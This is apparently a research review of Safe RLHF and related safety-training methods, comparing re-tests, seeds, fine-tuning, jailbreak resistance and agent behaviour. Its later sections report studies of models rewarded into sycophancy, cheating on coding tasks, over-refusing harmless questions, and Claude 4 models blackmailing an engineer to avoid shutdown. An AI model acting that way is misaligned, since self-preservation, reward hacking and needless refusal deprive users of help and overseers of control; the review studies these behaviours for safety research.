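GPT-4o judged only 51% of the released model's answers safe across all the prompts tested, down from 90.6%. Most of the drop comes from the choice of prompts. GPT-4o judged 81% of the answers safe on PKU-SafeRLHF, which resembles the training data, but 44% on four other collections. The lowest score, 22%, was for questions about physical safety. One of these asks for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. The request doesn't sound criminal or hateful, so a model needs to know that the advice is bad.

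The choice of prompts reversed a ranking. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both the cost model and GPT-4o rated Safe RLHF's released model safer than SACPO's, but on the other four collections GPT-4o rated SACPO's safer. RePO came first in every row of the table and lost on only one individual collection, a set of 40 controversial questions where SACPO did better.

### Safe RLHF's data with other algorithms

Xu and colleagues used Safe RLHF's data to compare PPO with DPO. They merged the separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings into a single preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. Their PPO policy therefore learned from one reward model, with no separate safety score.

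They then removed pairs in which both answers were labeled unsafe, and in a second step also removed pairs in which both were labeled safe. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. They used Safe RLHF's cost model to measure safety and its reward model to measure helpfulness relative to the released Safe RLHF model.

| Pairs used in training | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness |
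| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 99.5% | +1.69 | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 92.6% | +5.88 | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer | 94.9% | −8.04 | 95.8% | −2.86 |

The policies in the first row have different starting points, because only the DPO policy had extra SFT on safe answers from the dataset. DPO reached 55.4% without this extra training, and PPO reached 99.6% with it. PPO therefore leads by 44 points when neither policy has the extra training and by 28 points when both do.

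Leaving out pairs of two unsafe answers made the DPO policy safer and the PPO policy less safe. The PPO policy probably became less safe because the reward model no longer learned which of two unsafe answers was worse. Dai and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced their cost model with a plain classifier. Training DPO on such pairs raises the probability of an unsafe answer relative to a worse one, which may do more harm than good.

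The middle row also gives a rough idea of how SafeDPO would perform, since SafeDPO trains on the same pairs in the same order and adds a margin. DPO on these pairs was safer and much more helpful than DPO on all pairs, but much less safe than PPO.

In the last row, every remaining pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the labels contain almost no information about helpfulness. Xu and colleagues found that the PPO policy often declined to answer at all. Its safety rate rose by 2 points, while its helpfulness score fell by 14.

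On Llama 1 7B, PPO with the combined reward gave 98.6% safe answers, against 89.6% for the released Safe RLHF model, and its answers scored higher for helpfulness. One reward model, without a separate safety score, was evidently enough to do well on Safe RLHF's own test. The separate labels may still have been essential, since the merging rule depends on which answers are safe and which are more helpful.

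However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one reward rather than two. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO carefully and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation data, but they used the existing Safe RLHF model without further tuning. On another task, writing programs for beginner-level problems, three changes to PPO's settings raised the success rate from 18% to 44%. An untuned baseline can therefore make a method look much worse than it is.

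DPO also did better with fresh data. Xu and colleagues generated new answers with the policy, labeled them with a reward model, and repeated the process four times. The safety rate rose from 86.7% after the first round to 99.9%, but helpfulness stayed about 3 points below the released model's. Several methods now score above 98% on safety, so this test barely distinguishes between them on that measure.

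### Safe RLHF on other base models

Chittepu and colleagues trained both Safe RLHF and their own HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers to 100 unseen prompts. On Llama, GPT-4o-mini rated Safe RLHF's answer more helpful than the SFT model's in 76% of cases and more harmless in 77%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 73% and 61%. Since these results come from researchers who wanted to improve on Safe RLHF, they are good evidence that its gains over the SFT model hold on newer models.

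HC-RLHF in turn beat Safe RLHF on both criteria, though by a smaller margin. Its stricter safety constraint may explain the gain, but so may the reinforcement learning algorithm it used in place of PPO. In a separate experiment on the constraint itself, both methods kept the average cost under limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

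A different group, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), used Safe RLHF as a baseline on three models in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. For their own method, they trained one model to be more harmless and another to be less harmless, and subtracted the second model's weights from the first's. They did the same for helpfulness, then added both differences to the SFT model's weights to get their final model. A developer can adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. They also ran DPO with the merging rule that Xu and colleagues used, which they call "DPO-safe-first".

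The table gives three automatic judges' average scores for harmlessness. The third judge, Google's Perspective API, detects toxic language.

| Base model | Method | Cost model, sign reversed (higher is safer) | GPT-4o (higher is safer) | Perspective API (lower is safer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 5.04 | 7.48 | 0.065 |
| | Preference vectors | 3.59 | 7.89 | 0.050 |
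| | DPO-safe-first | −0.17 | 6.37 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe RLHF | 5.44 | 8.44 | 0.069 |
| | Preference vectors | 3.25 | 8.04 | 0.047 |
| | DPO-safe-first | −0.45 | 6.53 | 0.046 |
| Mistral 7B | Safe RLHF | 1.69 | 8.47 | 0.043 |
| | Preference vectors | 2.47 | 7.36 | 0.047 |
| | DPO-safe-first | −0.47 | 6.31 | 0.046 |

The cost model and GPT-4o both rank DPO-safe-first as the least safe of the three methods on every base model, but they order the other two differently on Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral. Perspective API rates DPO-safe-first the safest on both Llama models. It scores text for abusive wording, so it may rate politely written instructions for a crime as safer than a refusal that names the crime.

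Safe RLHF's effect on helpfulness also varied with the base model. On Mistral, Safe RLHF scored 3.4 for helpfulness with GPT-4o as the judge, while the four other methods in the study scored between 4.7 and 5.0. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 5.9, the second-highest of the five.

Liang and colleagues also measured over-refusal, which the original Safe RLHF paper had not done. Safe RLHF refused 21.2% of harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA, compared with 10.1% for preference vectors and 6.7% for DPO-safe-first. Some of Safe RLHF's safety advantage over DPO therefore probably comes from general caution. They don't report a refusal rate for the SFT model, so it is unclear how much of the 21.2% is due to Safe RLHF.

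Pandit and colleagues found less over-refusal when they tested Safe RLHF on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Human reviewers judged that the model answered 221 of the safe prompts and correctly refused 179 of the unsafe ones. The figures for their own method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, were 225 and 191. I would expect more needless refusals on XSTest because its safe prompts sound alarming, unlike most of TruthfulQA's. Differences between the trained models or the reviewers' standards may explain the discrepancy.

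### When the training score is also the test score

Many of these evaluations use the same reward or cost models that guided the training, or closely related ones, so a policy that has learned to exploit those models' mistakes will look better than it is.

Liang and colleagues built a second version of their preference vectors using PPO instead of DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the PPO version scored higher than the DPO version on the reward model's measure of helpfulness, 2.47 against 2.00, and was also safer by the cost model's measure. But it refused 69.8% of the harmless TruthfulQA questions, compared with 10.1% for the DPO version. Choosing by the reward and cost scores alone would therefore have favored a version that is of little use for factual questions.

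Chittepu and colleagues' results show a smaller gap. When HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both gave safe answers on Qwen2.5-3B, the reward model used in training scored HC-RLHF's answer higher in 92.2% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful in 57% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%. The two evaluations used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

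Pandit and colleagues report that Certifiable Safe RLHF gave safe answers to 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts, while Safe RLHF did so for only 22. They judged the answers with their own cost model, which they had trained on jailbreak examples they collected and then used to train the policy. The difference is too large to dismiss, but an outside judge might well find a smaller one.

They also argue that Safe RLHF's cost model responds to alarming keywords rather than meaning. They collected a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's own cost model classified only 94 of the answers as safe, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. On XSTest, the cost model classified only 32 of 450 answers correctly.

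These numbers are hard to reconcile with the other re-tests. Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model classified 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, while Peng and colleagues found 90.6%. Reversing the output of a classifier that is right 7% of the time would make it right 93% of the time. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful answers, so the sign would be easy to misread. Pandit and colleagues may instead have used a different threshold, or their prompts may have been unusually hard for the model to classify. Until someone repeats their test, it is weak evidence that the cost model is as bad as it appears.

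Using an outside judge does not fully remove the problem. When Xu and colleagues had people repeat GPT-4's comparisons of PPO with DPO on general dialogue, the people and GPT-4 agreed only about 60% of the time on whether one answer won or the pair tied. Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single safety score but also told it to reward answers that follow the user's instructions, so a bare refusal could lose points.

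Liang and colleagues' human evaluation is a useful check, although it covered only about 100 questions. People ranked answers from four methods, and a method's win rate is the share of the other answers it beat. Safe RLHF won 55.0% of comparisons on harmlessness, slightly more than preference vectors at 52.2%. On helpfulness it came last at 31.8%, compared with 77.5% for preference vectors. The human rankings in this study therefore supported both Safe RLHF's safety and its lower helpfulness.

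### Seeds and competitors' settings

Nearly all the safety rates above describe one trained policy per method, so they give no measure of the variation between seeds.

Liang and colleagues trained models with three seeds and compared the directions in which training had moved the weights, where a similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For models trained to be harmless, the average similarity between seeds was 0.998 with DPO and 0.896 with PPO, so the PPO runs varied more. A model trained with PPO generates its own answers during training, so small differences early on can lead to different training data later. Models with different weights can still behave alike, though, and they don't report safety rates for each seed.

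HC-RLHF has the most repeated runs. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times, each time on a new random sample of 1,000 prompts, and aimed for at most a 10% chance of exceeding the limit on average cost. None of the 30 models exceeded it. A true failure rate of 9.5% would still give a 5% chance of no failures in 30 runs, so the experiment only just supports the 10% target. All 30 models also passed the safety test before release, so the experiment never showed the test catching an unsafe one.

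An unchanged model can get different safety scores in different tests. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026), a paper on making models safer by scaling selected weights, reports two sets of safety rates for six unmodified chat models under GCG, an automated attack that adds optimised text to a harmful request. The two rates for each model differed by 0 to 5 points; Llama 3's were 72% and 77%. The attack texts may have differed between the tests, so the differences may not come only from generating new answers. They are still a reason to distrust a gain of a few points under attack.

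A method's measured safety gains can depend on the settings a competing team chooses when rerunning it. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with SACPO, the share of its answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that GPT-4o judged safe fell from 37% to 35%. In the original SACPO experiments, the share of safe answers rose from 48% to 69% on Alpaca-7B. Peng and colleagues used the same settings as the original team, which may not suit the smaller model.

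The same applies to RePO's lead over Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues say the comparison isolates the effect of ignoring negative costs. But on Llama 3.2 3B they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and on Alpaca-7B they compared their own training run with a downloaded model. Their runs with five seeds are better evidence for the idea than either comparison.

### Gains that exceed the noise

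When two equally good methods are compared pairwise, the gap between wins and losses is typically about the square root of the number of comparisons that didn't end in a tie. A gap more than about twice that size is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The table shows the results of this check for harmlessness.

| Comparison | Judge | Wins | Losses | Gap as a multiple of the typical chance gap |
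| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF against SFT, Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Safe RLHF against SFT, Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4o-mini | 61 | 9 | 6.2 |
| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF, Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 29 | 2.0 |
| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 33 | 1.8 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF against Safe RLHF | People | 677 | 455 | 6.6 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF against SACPO | People | 554 | 509 | 1.4 |

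Safe RLHF's improvement over SFT is far too large to be measurement noise. It appears whether the judge is the original cost model, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and three separate teams found it on other models. Liang and colleagues, for example, found that the average harmlessness score on Llama 3.2 3B rose from −2.27 to 5.04. Different seeds would probably change the size of the improvement but not remove it. How much of it comes from extra refusals is less certain.

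Xu et al. and Liang et al. independently found that PPO produces safer models than plain DPO on this data, so that result is also well supported. The advantage shrinks or disappears when developers filter the pairs or have the policy generate new answers, so it depends on the data as well as the algorithm.

RePO beat Safe RLHF by 13 to 24 points when GPT-4o judged the responses. That lead is larger than the noise from the choice of prompts, and the repeated runs support it. However, no other team in these studies has tested it, and the difference in settings could explain part of it. Certifiable Safe RLHF clearly beat Safe RLHF in human comparisons, but it changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

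HC-RLHF's gain in harmlessness over Safe RLHF is borderline on each base model. Both results favor HC-RLHF, which makes luck less likely, but each method had only one training run per model. HC-RLHF's gain in helpfulness is clearer, with 55 wins to 30 losses on Llama and 57 to 29 on Qwen2.5-3B. Certifiable Safe RLHF's lead over SACPO in harmlessness could easily be chance, and the ranking of SACPO and Safe RLHF depends on the test prompts.

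## Whether the gains survive further training, attack and new tasks

Companies rarely use a chat model exactly as its developer tested it. They fine-tune it on their own data, connect it to tools, and offer it to the public, including people who want to misuse it. Each of these can undo a safety gain that looked large at the end of training.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers. They used versions of two public datasets with no safety-related questions. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests. Both models fulfilled a substantially larger share of these after training on either dataset. The size of the increase also varied with the random seed. After four passes through one dataset,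 Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

The share rose far less when the researchers replaced the human-written answers with answers from the Llama model itself. The increase therefore probably came from the new content or style of the human-written answers, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the pretrained versions, which Meta and Mistral publish separately. If the team trained the pretrained versions, some of the rise may have come from the models learning to answer questions, including harmful ones, and the experiment would be weaker evidence that fine-tuning undoes safety training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which certainly had safety training, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning on the same data. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning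 service adds safety measures.

Qi, Panda and colleagues avoid this problem in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) by starting from the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned each model on several datasets and had GPT-4 judge its answers to 330 harmful instructions. Before fine-tuning, 1.5% of Llama's answers and 1.8% of Gemma's were harmful. The last two columns show the results when the researchers limited changes to the first few tokens of each answer.

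| Fine-tuning data | Llama | Gemma | Llama, first tokens protected | Gemma, first tokens protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% | 4.6% | 1.9% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data seriously damaged Llama's safety in two cases out of three and barely affected Gemma's. A customer therefore can't assume that harmless data make fine-tuning safe, or that fine-tuning always makes a model dangerous. Deliberately harmful data removed most of the safety training from both models.

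Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat with separate helpfulness and safety reward models, so a separate safety reward doesn't make the gain permanent. Qi and colleagues did not test a version trained with a combined reward, so it is unknown whether a separate safety reward makes the gain more or less durable than a combined one would.

### The first few tokens

Protecting only the start of each answer worked because much of these models' safety training affects only the start. The Llama chat model began 96% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but when Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The pretrained model already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve most of its effect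 by changing the opening words.

The researchers compared the chat models' next-token probabilities with the pretrained models' at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the pretrained models would have.

A hypothetical example shows why RLHF leaves this gap. Suppose a policy starts to comply with a dangerous request once in 1,000 answers and then finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time, so 0.09% of its answers are harmful. Teaching it to stop halfway would improve fewer than one answer in 1,000, so the average reward would hardly change. The policy also generates its own training answers, so these would rarely include the harmful openings it needs to learn to recover from. In supervised fine-tuning, people have no natural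 reason to write an example that begins with bomb-making instructions and then refuses to continue.

This weakness comes from training on a limited sample of answers, in which harmful openings become rarer as training succeeds. The objective itself doesn't require it. The formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of every complete answer by e^(reward/β). Among answers that share a harmful opening, this makes those that turn back more likely relative to those that carry on, provided the reward model scores them higher. A fully optimised policy would therefore be safe at any point in an answer, to the extent that its reward model was right.

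This also helps explain why fine-tuning can remove safety so quickly. When the researchers trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, the largest changes came in the first few tokens, where the model had been least likely to produce the examples' text. After six updates to its weights, 88% of its answers to the test instructions were harmful. Protecting the first five tokens prevented most of this loss of safety. The protection usually reduced performance on the intended task only slightly, though Llama scored 37.4% on school mathematics with it and 41.7% without it.

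### Resistance to attack

An attacker who can get a shallowly trained model past its opening refusal needs little further effort to get a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tested the Llama chat model against three kinds of attack, which succeeded between 37% and 84% of the time. Without an attack, the same model gave harmful answers to only 1.5% of the instructions, so its ordinary safety score was a very poor guide to its resistance.

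The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the attacks succeeded 1% to 19% of the time. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test uses ordinary instructions, so it would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

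Llama 2 dates from 2023, and these rates say little about how well current models resist attack. Researchers are still working on the explanation, though, and several have refined it:

- *Why it happens.* *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all concentrate learning on early tokens, partly because those tokens influence everything that follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version. After a clear opening, the model already predicts the rest of the answer confidently, so training produces only weak signals for changing it. This holds for any training objective, which suggests that a better reward model alone would not remove the problem.
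- *What the model still detects.* *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart in a model's internal activations as the answer gets longer, if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the activations there. The information needed to stop is present even when the model doesn't stop.
- *Whether preference training can go deeper.* In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training lowered the probability of unsafe text about three times as much as standard DPO did. The advantage was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the models also resisted attacks on the opening better.

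*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the safety training near the start of the answer. It replaces the stock refusal with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision that controls the rest of the answer. This could work well if the assessment is hard to manipulate, but the whole answer still depends on a short opening passage.

Shallow safety is therefore common with current methods but not inevitable. The staged training is particularly relevant to preference training in general because it extended safety further into the answer while still using preference comparisons.

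### Later reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly follow safety training with reinforcement learning on other tasks. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless factual questions using a search engine. The reward depended on giving the right answer in the right format and did not include safety.

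In ordinary use, the trained models refused harmful requests about as firmly as before. They often turned these requests into harmless searches, such as one for the legal consequences of money laundering. But the Llama model sent many harmful search queries even while its refusal score stayed high, so checking only its final answers would have missed them.

The difference was larger when a test prompt made the models search before they could refuse. The search-trained models then sent series of harmful queries, and in the worst cases the safety score of their queries fell by more than two thirds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward had taught the models to write queries that closely match the user's request, which helps with factual questions but is dangerous when the request is harmful. They repaired most of the damage during training by penalising queries whose internal activations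 resembled those of harmful searches. This restored the earlier level of safety within 200 steps without making the models worse at answering questions.

The reward can also conflict with safety more directly. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters received rewards for satisfying simulated users. Half of these users wanted either approval for something harmful, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, or flattery of their political views. Models could earn high rewards without encouraging harm, for instance by improving their tone, but many learned to tell these users what they wanted to hear.

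Larger models did this less when they played a therapist (the correlation with size was −0.84) but more when they gave general advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72), so size was not a reliable protection. A model's earlier score on jailbreak tests had almost no correlation with the harm it learned. Only a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, was a useful predictor, and mainly for general advice.

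Eshuijs and colleagues also found that training a model on its own answers gave some protection, because the model can be rewarded for a harmful answer only if it writes one, and a safe model seldom does. Training on answers from elsewhere lacks this protection. The finding is consistent with the much smaller loss of safety that Fraser and colleagues measured when they trained a model on its own answers.

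The protection is limited if training consistently rewards harm. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and being honest. They used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a model judge, a more elaborate method than ordinary RLHF. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests in one disguised form and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form.

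After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, up from 8%. The rate for models with constitutional training was 60%, but by 120 steps it had reached the original model's level. Models that had never learned the rule against harm showed a similar delay, so that rule in particular didn't cause it. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts kept the rate to 65% at 120 steps.

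Some effects of the earlier training survived. On a test of honesty, the constitution-trained models lied barely more often than before, while the original model's lying rose. More worryingly, the constitution-trained models still reasoned about their rules, but the rules did not control what they did. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

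### Safety that persisted in agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with agents. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but dangerous if carried out carelessly. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

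Plaut ran 27 models on every task, and two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Each DPO pair consisted of two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, updating only a small set of added weights, and tried several orders of training. Each configuration had three seeds, and each seed split the tasks differently into 72 for training and 72 for testing. The judge whose scores were used to train a model never tested it, so the model could not gain merely by exploiting that judge's quirks.

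The table gives the published scores averaged over the four models and both judges, for β = 0.05. GPT-5.1, which Plaut did not train, is a stronger model included for comparison.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released model, no further training | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
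| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| GPT-5.1, for comparison | 2.54 | 2.35 |

To measure how much safety survived, Plaut compared models trained on safety and then helpfulness with models trained on only one of the two:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

With the figures in the table, this is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or 84%. The average was also 84% when Plaut doubled β to 0.1, and it was between 80% and 92% with a larger set of added weights. But only about a tenth of the helpfulness gains survived later safety training at β = 0.05.

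The choice of baseline hardly matters, since measuring from the released models instead gives 86%. A more serious concern is that the helpfulness training may have been too weak. On its own, it barely changed average helpfulness, which was 2.21 compared with 2.22. The released models may have had little room to improve, but the safety-trained models had plenty, and helpfulness training raised their score by only 0.14. Plaut is sceptical that the training was ineffective but has not ruled it out. A stronger test would use helpfulness training already shown to work and check whether the safety gains survive it.

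### A trade-off that training did not escape

Across all the configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). A model trained for safety and helpfulness together also fell near this line, even though the data included attempts that did well on both. An agent can often score 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness just by identifying what information is missing and offering the user clear options. If it uses its tools to find that information before it acts, it can score 3 for both.

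This experiment is also a small test of combined versus separate labels. Averaging the safety and helpfulness scores, a form of fixed weighting, worked about as well as training on the two aims in turn. However, the combined dataset was much smaller, with about 2,100 or 3,600 pairs depending on the judge, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each separate aim.

The way Plaut selected the pairs may have hurt joint training even more. The preferred attempt had to lead by 2 points on the average of the two scores, and the highest possible average is 3, so a rejected attempt could average at most 1. A complete refusal typically averages 1.5, with 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. A reckless success typically averages 1.5 or 2, with 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. Neither would normally appear as a rejected attempt, so the joint data contained almost no pairs that directly trained the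 agent against the two behaviours that a safe and helpful agent most needs to avoid. This version of DPO did not produce a better balance, but training on other pairs might have. GPT-5.1's scores suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable.

### Why the results differ

Plaut had expected helpfulness training to erase the safety gains, as it had in earlier work on chat. One likely reason it didn't is that "safety" refers to different behaviour in chat and in ToolEmu. Chat studies usually count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but ordinary fine-tuning trains models to answer whatever the user asks. Most ToolEmu tasks don't call for refusal, and the safer action can also be the best way to do the job. For example, a model might check a patient's record before changing a dose.

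Plaut's data support this explanation. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated in the training attempts (R² = 0.01), so the helpfulness pairs did not systematically favour recklessness. Yang and colleagues also studied agents that used tools, in their case for search, but they tested them on harmful requests, and the agents' safety broke down under a probing prompt. So the kind of request seems to matter more than whether the model is an agent, although the two studies also trained their models differently.

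The training method may also be part of the answer. DPO keeps a model close to its starting point, here the safety-trained model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does not. Qi and colleagues preserved most of a chat model's safety by adding a similar restriction to the first few tokens. Plaut objects that the same restriction had allowed large changes during safety training. That is a fair point, but a restriction that allows large changes under strong training pressure can still prevent them when the pressure is weaker.

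Finally, Plaut trained and tested the models on the same family of tasks. The 84% figure is evidence that careful tool use can survive further training in tool use, but not that a chatbot fine-tuned on a company's customer service records will still refuse harmful requests.

### From chat to tools

Plaut also tested 19 open-weight models as released, and all scored poorly on safety. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Several had been through extensive safety training, but it evidently had not prevented this kind of mistake.

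RLHF on chat prompts can also hide misbehavior that persists in other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks from the company's own training environments. The model then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks. More varied prompts in the safety training were one of the remedies that worked.

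*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in a simpler setting. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. In standard tests, the malicious answers almost disappeared. When the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling the earlier training code, 0.41% were still malicious, about ten times the rate without that format.

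This remainder is small, only about ten answers out of 2,400, and most came from two of the eight test questions. The researchers also trained the model on example answers rather than with RLHF. The effect was far larger when they mixed the insecure code with good chat examples in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code, the model gave malicious answers 22% of the time in the code-like format and less than 0.4% of the time without it. Training on good chat examples afterwards removed much more of the problem than mixing them in, but in both cases a test in ordinary chat would have missed what was left.

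Anthropic found a related gap in its released Claude 4 models. In staged scenarios where they acted as agents, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to situations the safety training didn't cover. Nearly all of that training was chat-based RLHF without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its harmlessness training and varied the accompanying instructions, the harmful actions became much rarer, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

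Training on about 10,000 examples of proper behaviour in scenarios close to the test lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with Anthropic's own RLHF reward model worked even less well, probably because the reward model judged conduct in such situations poorly. A reward model can therefore misjudge the same situations as the policy it trains. Examples in which the model explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as many examples. A dataset in which the model only advised users on their own ethical dilemmas matched the 1% with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million. This dataset contained no agent tasks, so suitable chat data can improve an agent's behaviour.

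A low rate of misbehavior on one agent test can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four newer kinds of failure by leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These case studies don't estimate how often such failures occur.

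## What released systems show

A released system answers questions from millions of people whom no researcher selected, so its record is good evidence of whether the system is safe. The record is much weaker evidence about preference training, which is only one of the things that determine what a user sees. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training as the first of five kinds of protection. The others are safeguards that act while the model answers, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, "AI control" (watching the model itself and preventing unwanted actions), and a trusted access programme. A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter.

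To learn anything about one of these parts, researchers need results with the others switched off. DeepSeek has published some for DeepSeek-R1.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek trained R1 with a separate safety reward model. The later version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* includes a long safety evaluation of the full model on its own and of the official service, which adds a filter.

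The filter works in two steps. After each exchange, software checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with 11 written safety standards. The service retracts the answer if the conversation fails this review. A dangerous request that contains none of the keywords never reaches the second step.

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or refused. DeepSeek then added jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232 to the same questions and repeated the test. The scores for other companies' models reflect the effects of any filters those companies use.

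| System | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
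| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |

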